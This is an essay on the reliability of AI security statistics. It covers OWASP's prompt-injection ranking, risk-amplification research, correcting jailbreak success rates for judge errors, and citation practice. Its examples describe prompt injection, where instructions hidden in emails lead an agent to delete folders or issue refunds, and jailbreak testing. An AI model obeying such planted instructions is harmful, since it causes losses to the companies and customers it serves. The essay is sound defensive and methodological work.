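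Misinformation is a problem for this explanation because it came near the top of the incident record, even though a false answer from a chatbot has no version number or patch either. This may be because OWASP's fourth source, AIAAIC, collects cases of harm from AI rather than software flaws. The victim of a false answer may complain in public, while a company that suffers a prompt injection may never notice it or may keep quiet. If OWASP published the counts for each database separately, readers could check whether the misinformation cases come mainly from AIAAIC.

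Classification could also lower the count for prompt injection. Suppose hidden text in an email gets an AI agent to delete a folder. The cause is prompt injection, but the agent could delete the folder only because it had too much access, so a classifier might file the case under excessive agency. If OWASP gave each incident one category, the twelfth most common category can contain at most a twelfth of the 6,639 incidents, or 553. OWASP set aside another 1,075 records for lack of detail. If even half of those were injections, the ranking could be very different.

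The "incidents" in the data also include flaws that nobody has exploited, since a researcher can find a flaw, report it and get a CVE entry without anybody having suffered an attack. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real harm, but because it mixes flaws with harms, it isn't an objective check on expert opinion.

Another reason, according to OWASP's own document, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer attacks succeed and the public count understates the risk. This explanation is plausible, but on its own it would keep prompt injection in first place whatever the count, because a low count could always be attributed to companies' efforts to stop it. It needs to be tested, for example by checking whether companies with weak defences suffer many more injections than similar companies with strong ones. It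 also has to account for why sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the record, although companies presumably work hard to prevent it too.

People who discuss the list disagree about the defences. Patel regards the low count as a sign that they are working, whereas Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Both can be right only if the protection comes mostly from outside the model, for example from limits on what an agent can do.

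Voters may also have considered future harm. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo argues that prompt injection ranks first because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so each defence lowers the chance of an attack without removing it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, described it as an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. A practitioner who expects agents to gain access to more email accounts and payment systems could reasonably rank it first even if it had caused little harm so far.

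Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP first drew up the list three years ago, and prompt injection ranked first even then. Practitioners were therefore worried about it before they had a record of incidents.

Pillar published its 42-second figure in October 2024, and the earliest dated page with the 73% claim is from January 2026. Both are too late to have put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's first list, but they could have helped keep it there. Several pages credit the 73% figure to OWASP, and it seems credible because OWASP ranks prompt injection first. Voters who have seen the figure many times may in turn feel surer of that ranking, though nobody has tested this. OWASP could find out more by asking voters which statistics they remember, but people who already worry about prompt injection probably also read more about it, so remembering a figure wouldn't show that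 it influenced their vote.

Commercial interests are another possible influence. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers to keep in mind that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Security companies also sponsor the project. These ties don't show that anyone voted to promote a product, and people who work on AI security are the obvious ones to ask about it.

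The gaps in the databases could explain the twelfth place even if the voters made no mistake. The influence of repeated figures has the least direct evidence of these explanations, but experiments on other topics show that it could be real.

### How a repeated figure could change opinion

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described how this can reinforce itself. Someone expresses a worry, others find it more plausible because they have heard it, and they make it more familiar by repeating it. Some people join in because they take others' concern as information, and some because they don't want to look careless, which seems a real temptation for a security manager. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", who start this process on purpose.

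Their evidence came from case studies, such as the panic over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, and these can't separate a cascade from a reasonable response to danger. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the informational part in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They marked two-thirds of the balls in urn A "a" and two-thirds of those in urn B "b". They then chose an urn at random, and participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it had come from.

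If the first two people announce A and the third draws a "b", the third person's best guess is still A, because two draws for A and one for B make A twice as likely. Everyone after that should also say A, whatever they draw. Ten people's agreement may then reflect only two draws. When the urn is really B, the first two draws both point to A one time in nine. In most of the rounds where a cascade could start, participants ignored their own draw and followed the others.

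The participants in this experiment acted reasonably, but listeners could not tell that the later announcements added no evidence. The pages that repeat the 73% figure have the same weakness. But the participants knew that the first two people had drawn a ball, while nobody has found the original audit.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework in which scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners act as "stations" that select and interpret information about a danger before passing it on. The public reaction can itself cause harm, such as lost sales or new regulation, so a small danger can have large consequences. Stations can also play a danger down. Because the framework allows both outcomes, it is better for describing what happened to a figure than for predicting what will happen to a new one.

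*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which 15 chains of ten people discussed triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain read about its benefits and risks and then told the second person, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people shaped them to fit what they already believed. The speaker's level of alarm was much more likely to survive than the facts were. In a statistic about AI vulnerabilities, a condition such as "of breached organisations" is the kind of detail likely to disappear early.

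Reading the original source may not undo the effect. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran similar chains on nuclear power and food additives. They gave one person late in each chain the original balanced text as well as the previous person's message, but the messages stayed negative.

Repetition can also make people more likely to believe a statement that isn't alarming. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how sure they were that various statements of fact were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale for statements that appeared every time, but didn't rise for new statements. The effect was the same for true and false statements. The rise was only half a point, so repetition is unlikely to convince a confident sceptic. The usual explanation for the effect is that familiar statements are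 easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Expertise may not stop repetition from making a figure more believable. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted something the participants knew. They tested general knowledge, such as what a kilt is, rather than professional judgement. But a security engineer is less likely to know the true prevalence of prompt injection than a student is to know such a fact, so the engineer's knowledge may offer no more protection.

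*The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, is the most relevant of these studies to the problem of copied statistics. Participants read several news articles that made the same economic forecast. For some participants, each article relied on a different original source, and for others, all the articles relied on the same one. Both groups were about equally confident in the forecast. Wondrasek made the same mistake by counting Cisco's supposed audit as independent support, and the experiment suggests that most readers would not have noticed.

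The last mechanism is denominator neglect, in which people respond to the number of bad cases and overlook the total. Yamagishi (1997) asked students in Japan to rate the riskiness of various causes of death. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Similarly, readers may find the count of about 15,300 prompt injections on the web more worrying than a rate of eight affected pages in a million.

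The form of a figure can also change experts' decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. The risk was identical, but the first version may have made readers picture 20 violent people. This is strong evidence of the effect, though the decision was hypothetical and had nothing to do with computers.

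There is less research on security professionals. In *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?* (2016), Mersinas and colleagues had professionals and students choose between ways of avoiding losses. Neither group simply minimised the expected loss, so the numbers professionals see don't fully determine their decisions. But the experiment used lotteries with stated odds, and no study seems to link a specific AI vulnerability figure to a decision about what to buy, build or regulate.

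Such a study would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could randomly assign several hundred security managers to three groups and give them all the same description of a company and its budget. The first group would see only the description, the second would also see the 73% claim, and the third would see the claim with a warning that nobody can find its source. If the second group spent more on defences against prompt injection than the first, the claim would have changed their decisions. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the warning helps.

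### Opinion quoted as evidence of danger

Darktrace, a security vendor, reported in 2026 that 92% of the security professionals it surveyed were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security. Their concern could be sensible, but the survey measures opinion, not how many agents have been attacked. A reader who cites it as proof of danger is relying on whatever made the respondents concerned. If that was a page of statistics, the survey result partly reflects those statistics and isn't independent evidence for them.

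A very high percentage can also include many people who are only mildly concerned. Suppose that 8% of respondents are "not at all" concerned, 50% "slightly", 30% "moderately" and 12% "very". A vendor could report that 92% are concerned, and another writer could report that 58% have little or no concern. Readers need the wording of the question and the full set of answers to choose between the two.

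Surveys can also ask about experience, which is closer to evidence of danger, but reporters often state the results without mentioning the respondents. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, writes that a survey by IRONSCALES, an email security company, "found most enterprises deploying AI agents have already experienced a security incident involving one". IRONSCALES surveyed 501 American IT and security professionals. The survey recorded what those people said about their employers, and two respondents from one large company could have described the same incident. The claim also concerns only companies that deploy agents, so the number of relevant answers may be well below 501. Cross adds that the gap between deployment and security is still widening, but a single survey can't show this without an earlier one for comparison.

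OWASP's ranking also began as opinion and came to be reported as fact. Infosecurity Magazine opened its report by calling prompt injection "the most dangerous threat" from language models, and SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* repeated the sentence almost word for word. Both went on to mention the low number of incidents. But the ranking is based three-quarters on a vote, so first place shows which risk practitioners rank highest. That risk may deserve the most attention even if it has not done the most damage.

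Other writers stress the part of the method that sounds more objective. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, on the website of Akamai, which sells an AI firewall, that the new order reflects "real-world incident data and production deployment trends". That sentence leaves out the vote, which decided most of the ranking. A reader who saw only this description would assume that prompt injection comes first because it causes the most incidents, but the incident data alone would have removed it from the list.

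### Wasted money and ignored flaws

A manager who believes an inflated figure may buy the wrong defence. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. If the manager reads "73% of deployments have prompt injection flaws" as a 73% chance of a successful attack this year, the expected loss will seem to be $730,000, and a $100,000 filter will look like good value. But the 73% is the share of deployments with a flaw, not the chance of a successful attack. If that chance is really 1%, the expected loss is $10,000, and the company would do better to spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on its cloud settings, which were among the most common causes of the AI breaches IBM studied.

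A company could also make the opposite mistake and cancel all its work on prompt injection after learning that the 73% has no source. The flaw that Soroko and Fogel describe exists whatever the true percentage is. If the same assistant can issue refunds, a customer could get one by hiding an instruction in an email. A company can test its own assistant for this in an afternoon.

Whether it is worse to overspend on defences or to ignore a flaw depends on what the AI system can do. Overspending is the bigger danger for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, but ignoring a flaw in an agent that can move money or delete records could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter.

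People who have seen false alarms become less responsive to later warnings, but an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggests that the effect is small. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants managed a road treatment budget and decided each night whether to pay for salt, using forecasts of freezing weather and advice on whether to salt. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice slightly less and followed it slightly less often. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did. Security warnings that include a figure's conditions and uncertainty might have a similar benefit, although security teams may never find out whether a warning was right, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next morning.

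Lambros advises spending first on the risks where the vote and the incidents agree, since these are "two independent lines of evidence". They are probably less independent than that, because practitioners read about the same flaws that end up in the databases. It is also unclear which risk the rule favours. Invicti names sensitive information disclosure as the only risk on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. A risk that voters overlooked and the databases did not record would get no money.

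Limiting what an AI system can reach is easier to justify, because it helps whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. If the assistant can draft a refund but a person has to approve it, neither a hidden instruction nor a mistake by the model can do much damage. OWASP recommends this approach throughout the 2026 list, though approving the refunds takes somebody's time. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that restricting agents also stops them from finding and repairing security flaws, and would rather improve how quickly they detect and correct failures. That may suit an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but money refunded to a thief is hard to recover.

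## How far to discount a figure, and how to cite it

A company can limit what its assistant may do without knowing any statistics, but a budget request or a policy paper often needs a number. A fixed discount, such as halving every figure from a vendor, won't correct published figures, because they are wrong by different amounts and in different directions.

Even one judge can cause errors in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that recognises 90% of the answers it should accept but also accepts 30% of those it should reject. They write about correct answers rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. If this judge assessed attacks on three chatbots, the results might look like this:

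| Reported success rate | True success rate | Change needed | Result of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | Remove all of it | 15% |
| 60% | 50% | Cut by a sixth | 30% |
| 84% | 90% | Raise slightly | 42% |

For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 75%. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

Halving doesn't rescue an untraced figure either. Half of 73% is 36.5%, and nobody has produced a study that supports that number.

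### The procedure

1. Trace the figure. If nobody can produce the measurement behind it, set it aside.
2. Restate it with its unit and denominator, such as "60 of 100 requests".
3. Undo the aggregation. If the rate covers several tries, work out what it implies for one try, or for as many tries as a real attacker would get.
4. Correct for the judge's mistakes.
5. Widen the result to allow for the size of the sample.
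6. Check which version of the model the testers used and whether anyone still runs it.
7. Compare the test with the system that the decision is about.
8. Write down a range, or "no usable estimate".

A reader who can see at once that the tested model is no longer on sale can skip the arithmetic.

### A worked example: "60% of attacks succeed"

Suppose a fictional vendor runs the headline "60% of attacks succeed" about a chatbot. According to the full report, testers tried each of 100 harmful requests ten times and got at least one success on 60 of them. The 60% is therefore the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries. The word "attacks" is misleading because it suggests that 60% of individual attempts succeeded.

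The share of single tries that succeed could be much lower. To find out how low, assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that the tries at each request are independent. The lowest average occurs when all the requests are equally hard. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10, and this must equal the 40% of requests that never worked:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.4

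*p* = 1 − 0.4^(1/10) = 0.088, or 8.8%

If some requests are easier than others, the average success rate per try has to be higher to reach 60%, because making an easy request easier adds little when it would probably succeed within ten tries anyway. For example, if half the requests never work and the other half work 17.5% of the time, the average is still about 8.8%, but only 43% of the requests succeed within ten tries.

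The average one-try rate can't be above 60%, because any request that works on the first try also counts as a success over ten tries. It is exactly 60% if 60 of the requests work every time and the other 40 never do. The average is therefore between 8.8% and 60%. If the testers had made 100 tries at each request, the same headline figure would be compatible with any average from 0.9% to 60%.

If the testers rewrote each request after a refusal, the tries weren't independent, and the first try may have failed for every request. A reader could then conclude only that at least 60 of up to 1,000 tries succeeded, or at least 6%.

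Next comes the judge. If it wrongly flags 2% of outputs, a chatbot that never complies has a 0.98^10 = 82% chance of getting through ten tries without a false flag. The vendor would report an 18% success rate over ten tries when there were no successes at all. (This treats the judge's mistakes as independent.)

If the judge flags every real success, correcting for false flags lowers the ten-try success rate from 60% to 51%. A request counts as a failure only if all ten tries fail and the judge flags none of them. The 40% of requests that the vendor counted as failures are therefore 82% of the true failures, because the judge wrongly flags at least one try in the other 18%. That makes the true failure rate 0.4 ÷ 0.817 = 49%. Subtracting 18 points from 60% would remove too much, because some of the false flags fall on requests that really did succeed. Repeating the earlier calculation with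 51% gives a one-try rate between 6.9% and 51%.

The sample size is 100 requests rather than 1,000 tries, because ten tries at one request reveal little about other requests. For 60 out of 100, the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of 49.7% to 69.7%. Correcting both ends for the judge's mistakes gives the last row of the table.

| After this step | Success within ten tries | Success on one try |
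|---|---|---|
| Restating the figure | 60% | Unknown |
| Undoing the aggregation | 60% | 8.8% to 60% |
| Correcting for a 2% false positive rate | 51% | 6.9% to 51% |
| Allowing for 100 requests | 38% to 63% | 5% to 63% |

Most of the width in the last column comes from not knowing how the successes were spread across the requests. The vendor could remove that uncertainty by publishing the number of requests that worked on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers often can't undo an aggregation unless the testers kept very detailed logs. The existing logs weren't good enough for their own paper, so they had to run new experiments.

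The last two checks can make the whole range irrelevant. Suppose the vendor tested a model without filters in March 2025, and the model's developer has since replaced it. A library whose chatbot runs on a newer model with a filter should write "no usable estimate". The range still describes the old model, so a historian of AI safety could use it.

No standard discount applies to older figures, because a newer model isn't always harder to attack. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against a fixed set of attacks but worse against a trained attacker. A figure for one model therefore can't be converted into a figure for its successor, even if models have improved on average.

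Comparing a test with one's own system mostly means asking what an attacker could send, how many tries they would get before somebody noticed, and what the system could do if it followed the attacker's instructions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, tells evaluators to make clear whether a result describes a single try or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. A company whose system is unlike any in the published tests is usually better off testing it than adjusting someone else's number. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing such a test around an organisation's needs.

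### Correcting a one-shot rate

If the testers tried each request only once, a reader can correct for the judge's mistakes directly. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate gives the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

TPR is again the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting the results of imperfect screening tests.

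The formula depends on several assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the most basic one, that TPR must be greater than FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing. Somebody must also have measured both rates against human verdicts, and those verdicts must have been correct. Finally, the judge must have the same error rates on the test replies as on the replies that people checked.

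Suppose testers try 500 requests once each and the judge flags 120 replies, or 24%. People have also checked 200 other replies, half of them real successes. The judge recognised 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flagged 10 of the 100 failures. The corrected rate is:

*a* = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.175, or 17.5%

This estimate is less precise than it looks, because the judge's error rates come from only 200 replies. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this, and here it runs from about 9% to 25%. An uncorrected interval based only on the 500 replies would be narrower, at 20% to 28%, but it would exclude the best estimate of 17.5%.

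If the judge had flagged only 6% of the replies, the formula would give −5%. Lee and colleagues cut off their interval at zero in such cases. A negative estimate means that successes were too rare for this judge to measure, but there may still have been some.

Publishers often omit the judge's error rates. When they do, a reader can try a range of plausible values and see how much the corrected figure changes. For a reported 24%, an FPR between 5% and 15% and a TPR between 80% and 95% give true rates from 11% to 25%. The FPR and TPR ranges are guesses, and anyone who publishes the result should say so.

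Using error rates from a test of a different model is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The formula divides by this difference, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected one. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both results, a comparison in biology showed the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

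A poor correction for the judge's errors can be worse than none. If the judge can barely tell successes from failures, or its error rates come from another model, it is best to report the raw figure with a warning and not use it to rank anything.

### When to revise a figure upwards

Sceptical readers tend to look for reasons to lower a figure, but tests can also miss successful attacks.

A low success rate may only show that the testers' attacks were weak. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that poor prompting can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. The guide excludes attack testing, but the same reasoning applies. For example, Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 far more often than the fixed attacks did.

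**Persistent attackers.** A real attacker may make more attempts than the testers did. In the worked example, 60% of requests succeeded within ten tries, before any correction for the judge. An attacker with 50 independent tries would succeed on between 60% and 99% of requests. The figure would be 60% if the other 40% of requests never work, and 99% if all requests are equally hard, because the chance of a request failing in all five sets of ten tries would then be 0.4^5, or about 1%.

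**Missed successes.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that AI judges checking conversations with agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure they should have noticed. If a judge recognises 20% of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, a reported success rate of 3% means a true rate of 15%. Without data that people have checked, a reported rate of zero doesn't put any upper limit on the true rate.

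**Defences tested only against known attacks.** If a filter stops all 200 attacks on a list, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 0% to 1.8%. That interval applies only to attacks like those on the list, not to one that someone invents later after studying the filter. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* describes a test with no successful attacks as more dangerous than a dramatic failure, because it is easy to read too much into it.

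**Undetected incidents.** Companies can report only the attacks they notice. Monitoring software may miss a prompt injection, Lambros writes on RockCyber's blog, because it usually looks for errors, repeated attempts and garbled output. A model that follows a planted instruction produces none of these and answers as confidently as usual.

A company can plant harmless attacks to estimate how many real ones it misses. If staff hide 20 test instructions in incoming emails and the monitoring detects five, it catches about a quarter. A company with two real incidents on record would then estimate that there were about eight in total. This estimate is very rough because two incidents are very few and real attackers may hide their instructions better than the staff did.

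If nobody has measured the size of one of these effects, a reader shouldn't make up a multiplier for it. It is better to write "at least 3%, by this test" and give no upper limit.

### Deciding without a rate

Many readers will end up with "no usable estimate" and still have to make a decision. They can often base it on how much damage an attack could cause.

Suppose a gym chain has an AI assistant that can cancel memberships. The chain has 10,000 members who each pay $300 a year, so an instruction hidden in an email could in theory cost it $3 million. The chain could limit the assistant to 20 cancellations a day and have staff handle the rest. If someone would notice an attack within a day, the limit reduces the largest possible loss to $6,000. If the extra work costs $3,000 a year, the limit is worth having as long as the yearly chance of the worst case is above about one in 1,000 ($3,000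 ÷ $2,994,000).

The manager only needs to know whether the chance of a disastrous attack this year is above one in 1,000, not whether 5% or 63% of attacks succeed. With an assistant that reads email from strangers, few people could confidently rule out a chance that high.

This kind of reasoning can justify almost any expense if people are free to imagine the damage. The damage estimate should come from a list of what the system can do, such as the accounts it can open and the payments it can make. In the gym's case, many members would also rejoin after an apology, so $3 million is too high. At a more realistic $300,000, the limit pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above about one in 100, and it is less obvious that the chance is that high.

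Lambros also recommends looking at a company's own exposure before any published ranking. For the gym, that means counting the emails from strangers that the assistant reads and the cancellations it makes in a normal week.

### What to include when citing a figure

A figure for attack success needs these facts next to it:

- who ran the test, when, and whether they sell protection against the risk
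- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on
- what counted as a success, and who or what judged it
- the numerator and denominator, with their unit
- the number of tries allowed
- the margin of uncertainty, or at least the size of the sample

For a prevalence figure, the reader needs to know the population instead of the number of tries. For a time to compromise, the reader needs to know when timing began and how the testers treated attacks that never succeeded.

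Here is a sentence that leaves out nearly all of this:

> DeepSeek fails 100% of safety tests.

And here is a version that a reader could check:

In January 2025, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that an automated search jailbroke DeepSeek R1 on all 50 harmful requests they drew at random from the HarmBench list. They did not say how many tries each request took.

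The second version is too long for a headline. "Cisco test jailbreaks DeepSeek R1 on all 50 requests" fits and keeps the tester, the model and the denominator. The rest can go in the first paragraph. A sentence saying that the number of tries is missing is worth including, because readers will otherwise assume one try.

Even a statistics page can cite figures well. Aona sells tools for monitoring staff's use of AI, and its *AI Security Statistics 2026* has almost the same purpose as Cankurt's page of the same name. Aona's page keeps the conditions on IBM's 13% and 97%, and points out that first place on OWASP's list "is not an incident rate". It also gives the date its sources were last reviewed, although the IBM figures come from the 2025 edition and there is now a newer one.

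A writer who has seen a figure only in a news story should cite the news story, for example as "according to Fortune's account of a Cisco test". Citing the original study without opening it hides any mistake the reporter made. It is best to leave out an untraced figure unless the figure itself is the subject. If a manager asks whether the 73% is true, for example, the writer should say that nobody has found the audits.

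### What publishers should disclose

Several organisations have published reporting standards for AI evaluations since 2025, though few deal directly with attacks. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and governance frameworks gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously.

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and elsewhere. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If a model did the grading, they should also report whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but nearly all of these items apply equally well to jailbreaks. STREAM rates only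 the quality of the report, so a report on a badly designed test could still get full marks.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, introduced draft voluntary practices in January 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft calls for evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond their results. A follow-up, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analysing test results can mix up different notions of performance, such as a model's score on 100 particular questions and its likely score on all similar questions.

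ISED asks evaluators to report confidence intervals with almost every result and to disclose any relationship with the model's developer. The need for disclosure applies equally to vendors that sell protection.

The International Network's guide says that evaluators who use automated scoring should check it against human judgements on a representative sample. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But the guide doesn't cover attack testing or the interpretation of results, which are what a reader of jailbreak statistics most needs help with. Chouldechova and colleagues address part of this need. They recommend that testers define success before they start, check that the requests break the rules, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

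Publishers also need to disclose the tests they left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. A vendor that tests 20 chatbots and publishes only the three worst results can describe those three accurately and still mislead readers.

ISED advises against publishing anything that would help people misuse a model, including jailbreak prompts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

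A publisher can keep its attacks secret and still let readers check its numbers. It could release a table that leaves out the prompts and replies but has one row for each try, giving a code for the request, the number of the try, the judge's verdict and, for a random sample, a person's verdict. Anyone could then calculate the one-try rate, the ten-try rate and the judge's error rates, and the range of 5% to 63% in the worked example would become narrow enough to be useful.

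### Correcting a figure that has already spread

Someone who has published a wrong figure should correct it on the same page, with a date, and explain what changed. Silently replacing the number leaves anyone who copied the old one with no way of finding out why the two differ. A good correction starts with the right information, since repetition can make a false claim more believable. For example:

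> Correction, 3 December 2026: IBM found that 13% of 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach, had an AI breach. An earlier version of this article applied the 13% to organisations in general.

The next step is to tell the editors of the page the writer copied the mistake from, and of any pages that cite the writer's article, since they are the most likely to pass it on. The page that others cite most should come first, because correcting it stops new copies, although old ones will stay online. A useful message quotes the sentence, links to the original study and suggests a replacement, so that an editor can check and fix the mistake in a few minutes.

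If the writer can't find a source for a figure, the correction should say that the figure has no known source and remove it from the argument. Any conclusion that depended on it needs other support or has to be removed too. Changing the credit from one page to another only adds to the confusion.
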